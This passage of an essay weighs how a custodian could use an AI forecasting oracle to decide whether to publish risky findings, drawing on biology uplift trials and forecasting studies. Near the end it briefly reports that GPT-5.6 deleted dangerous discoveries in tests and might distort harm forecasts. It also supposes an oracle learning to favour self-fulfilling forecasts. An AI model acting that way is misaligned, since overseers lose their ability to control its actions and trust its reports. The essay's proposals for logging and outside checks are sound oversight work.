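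The trial is weak evidence against uplift because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence that written tests overstate how much a model helps in practice. One of the models available to participants had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

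The result may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate.

A custodian could run a similar trial by giving half the participants a harmless finding of the same type as the dangerous one. But the trial would need more than 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one-point uplift in the earlier example, from 6.6% to 7.6%.

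Smaller trials are still useful for testing the oracle, which could predict each result before anyone knows it. Parry, Williams and colleagues have already tested human forecasters this way, asking 77 people to predict the outcome of Hong's trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
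| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and did worst, though there were only 17 of them. An oracle that has read every virology textbook might similarly overestimate what a beginner can do with a good explanation.

### Too few catastrophes to learn from

Forecasters improve by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong, but nobody can do that with catastrophes. Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

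Waiting to see whether such an outbreak happens would do little to narrow the uncertainty about the yearly risk. The chance of a century without one would be 74% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and still 37% if it were 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions about the near future and found them about equally accurate. Their accuracy on these easier questions therefore gives a custodian no reason to prefer either group's view of rarer dangers.

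The custodian can test the oracle on steps that happen often, such as rediscovery, software repairs and laboratory trials. For the harm itself, it should check whether any plausible value would change the decision. When *q* is 0.4 and the loss from secrecy is 36, withholding is better whenever *h* is above 60, so the custodian only has to judge whether the harm exceeds 60. That is easy for many findings but still difficult for a pandemic risk.

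### Forecasts that change what happens

If the oracle predicts that rivals will reach a finding within a month, the custodian may publish at once, and nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. The custodian can then check the oracle's forecasts only for findings it expected to stay secret. To correct this, the custodian could withhold a random sample of harmless findings regardless of the forecast, though this would delay their publication.

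A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. A health agency told that a vaccine will take five years may decide not to fund one. The custodian should therefore ask about specific choices, such as how likely a vaccine is within two years if three developers see the finding now, compared with if nobody does. An oracle rewarded for being right could also learn to favour forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict. The training proposed for Scientist AI aims to avoid this.

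### Asking for an attack plan by accident

To estimate how much a finding would help an attacker, the oracle may work through the attack, listing what the attacker already has, what the finding adds and what is still missing. Those notes could be more dangerous than the finding. If Ekins had asked an oracle how much his list of molecules would help a poisoner, a thorough answer might have included which ones were easiest to make. Asking about rediscovery carries the same risk, since the oracle may answer by finding the shortest route to the discovery.

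The custodian would do better to lock the working away and let two or three vetted people read it. If it deleted the working and kept only the final number, nobody could check the reasoning or notice an omission. It could also start by describing only the field, the likely attackers and the equipment they would need, and asking how often comparable publications have led to misuse. The answer will be less accurate, but it will often be enough to show that a finding is nowhere near the threshold, so the custodian would need to ask the detailed question only in close cases.

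### A custodian with a stake in the answer

An AI company may want to publish a finding to attract customers, or withhold it for its own use. If the company writes the questions, runs the oracle and sets the monthly cost of secrecy, it can easily get the answer it wants. In the original example, raising *q* from 0.60 to 0.68 changes the recommendation from withholding to publishing, and few forecasters could defend one figure over the other.

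The company could also ask again, because language models often give different answers to the same question. If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a convenient forecast, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one.

The custodian should decide which questions to ask and how much weight to give the harms of secrecy before it has a finding to judge, and it should log every forecasting attempt. An outside body should put the same questions to another developer's model and to a few vetted human forecasters. This would also offer some protection if the forecasting model is untrustworthy, since a model that deletes dangerous discoveries, as GPT-5.6 did in tests, might also distort its forecasts of their harm. Models trained on similar text may agree because they share the same errors, so human forecasts are worth having even where AI is usually as accurate.
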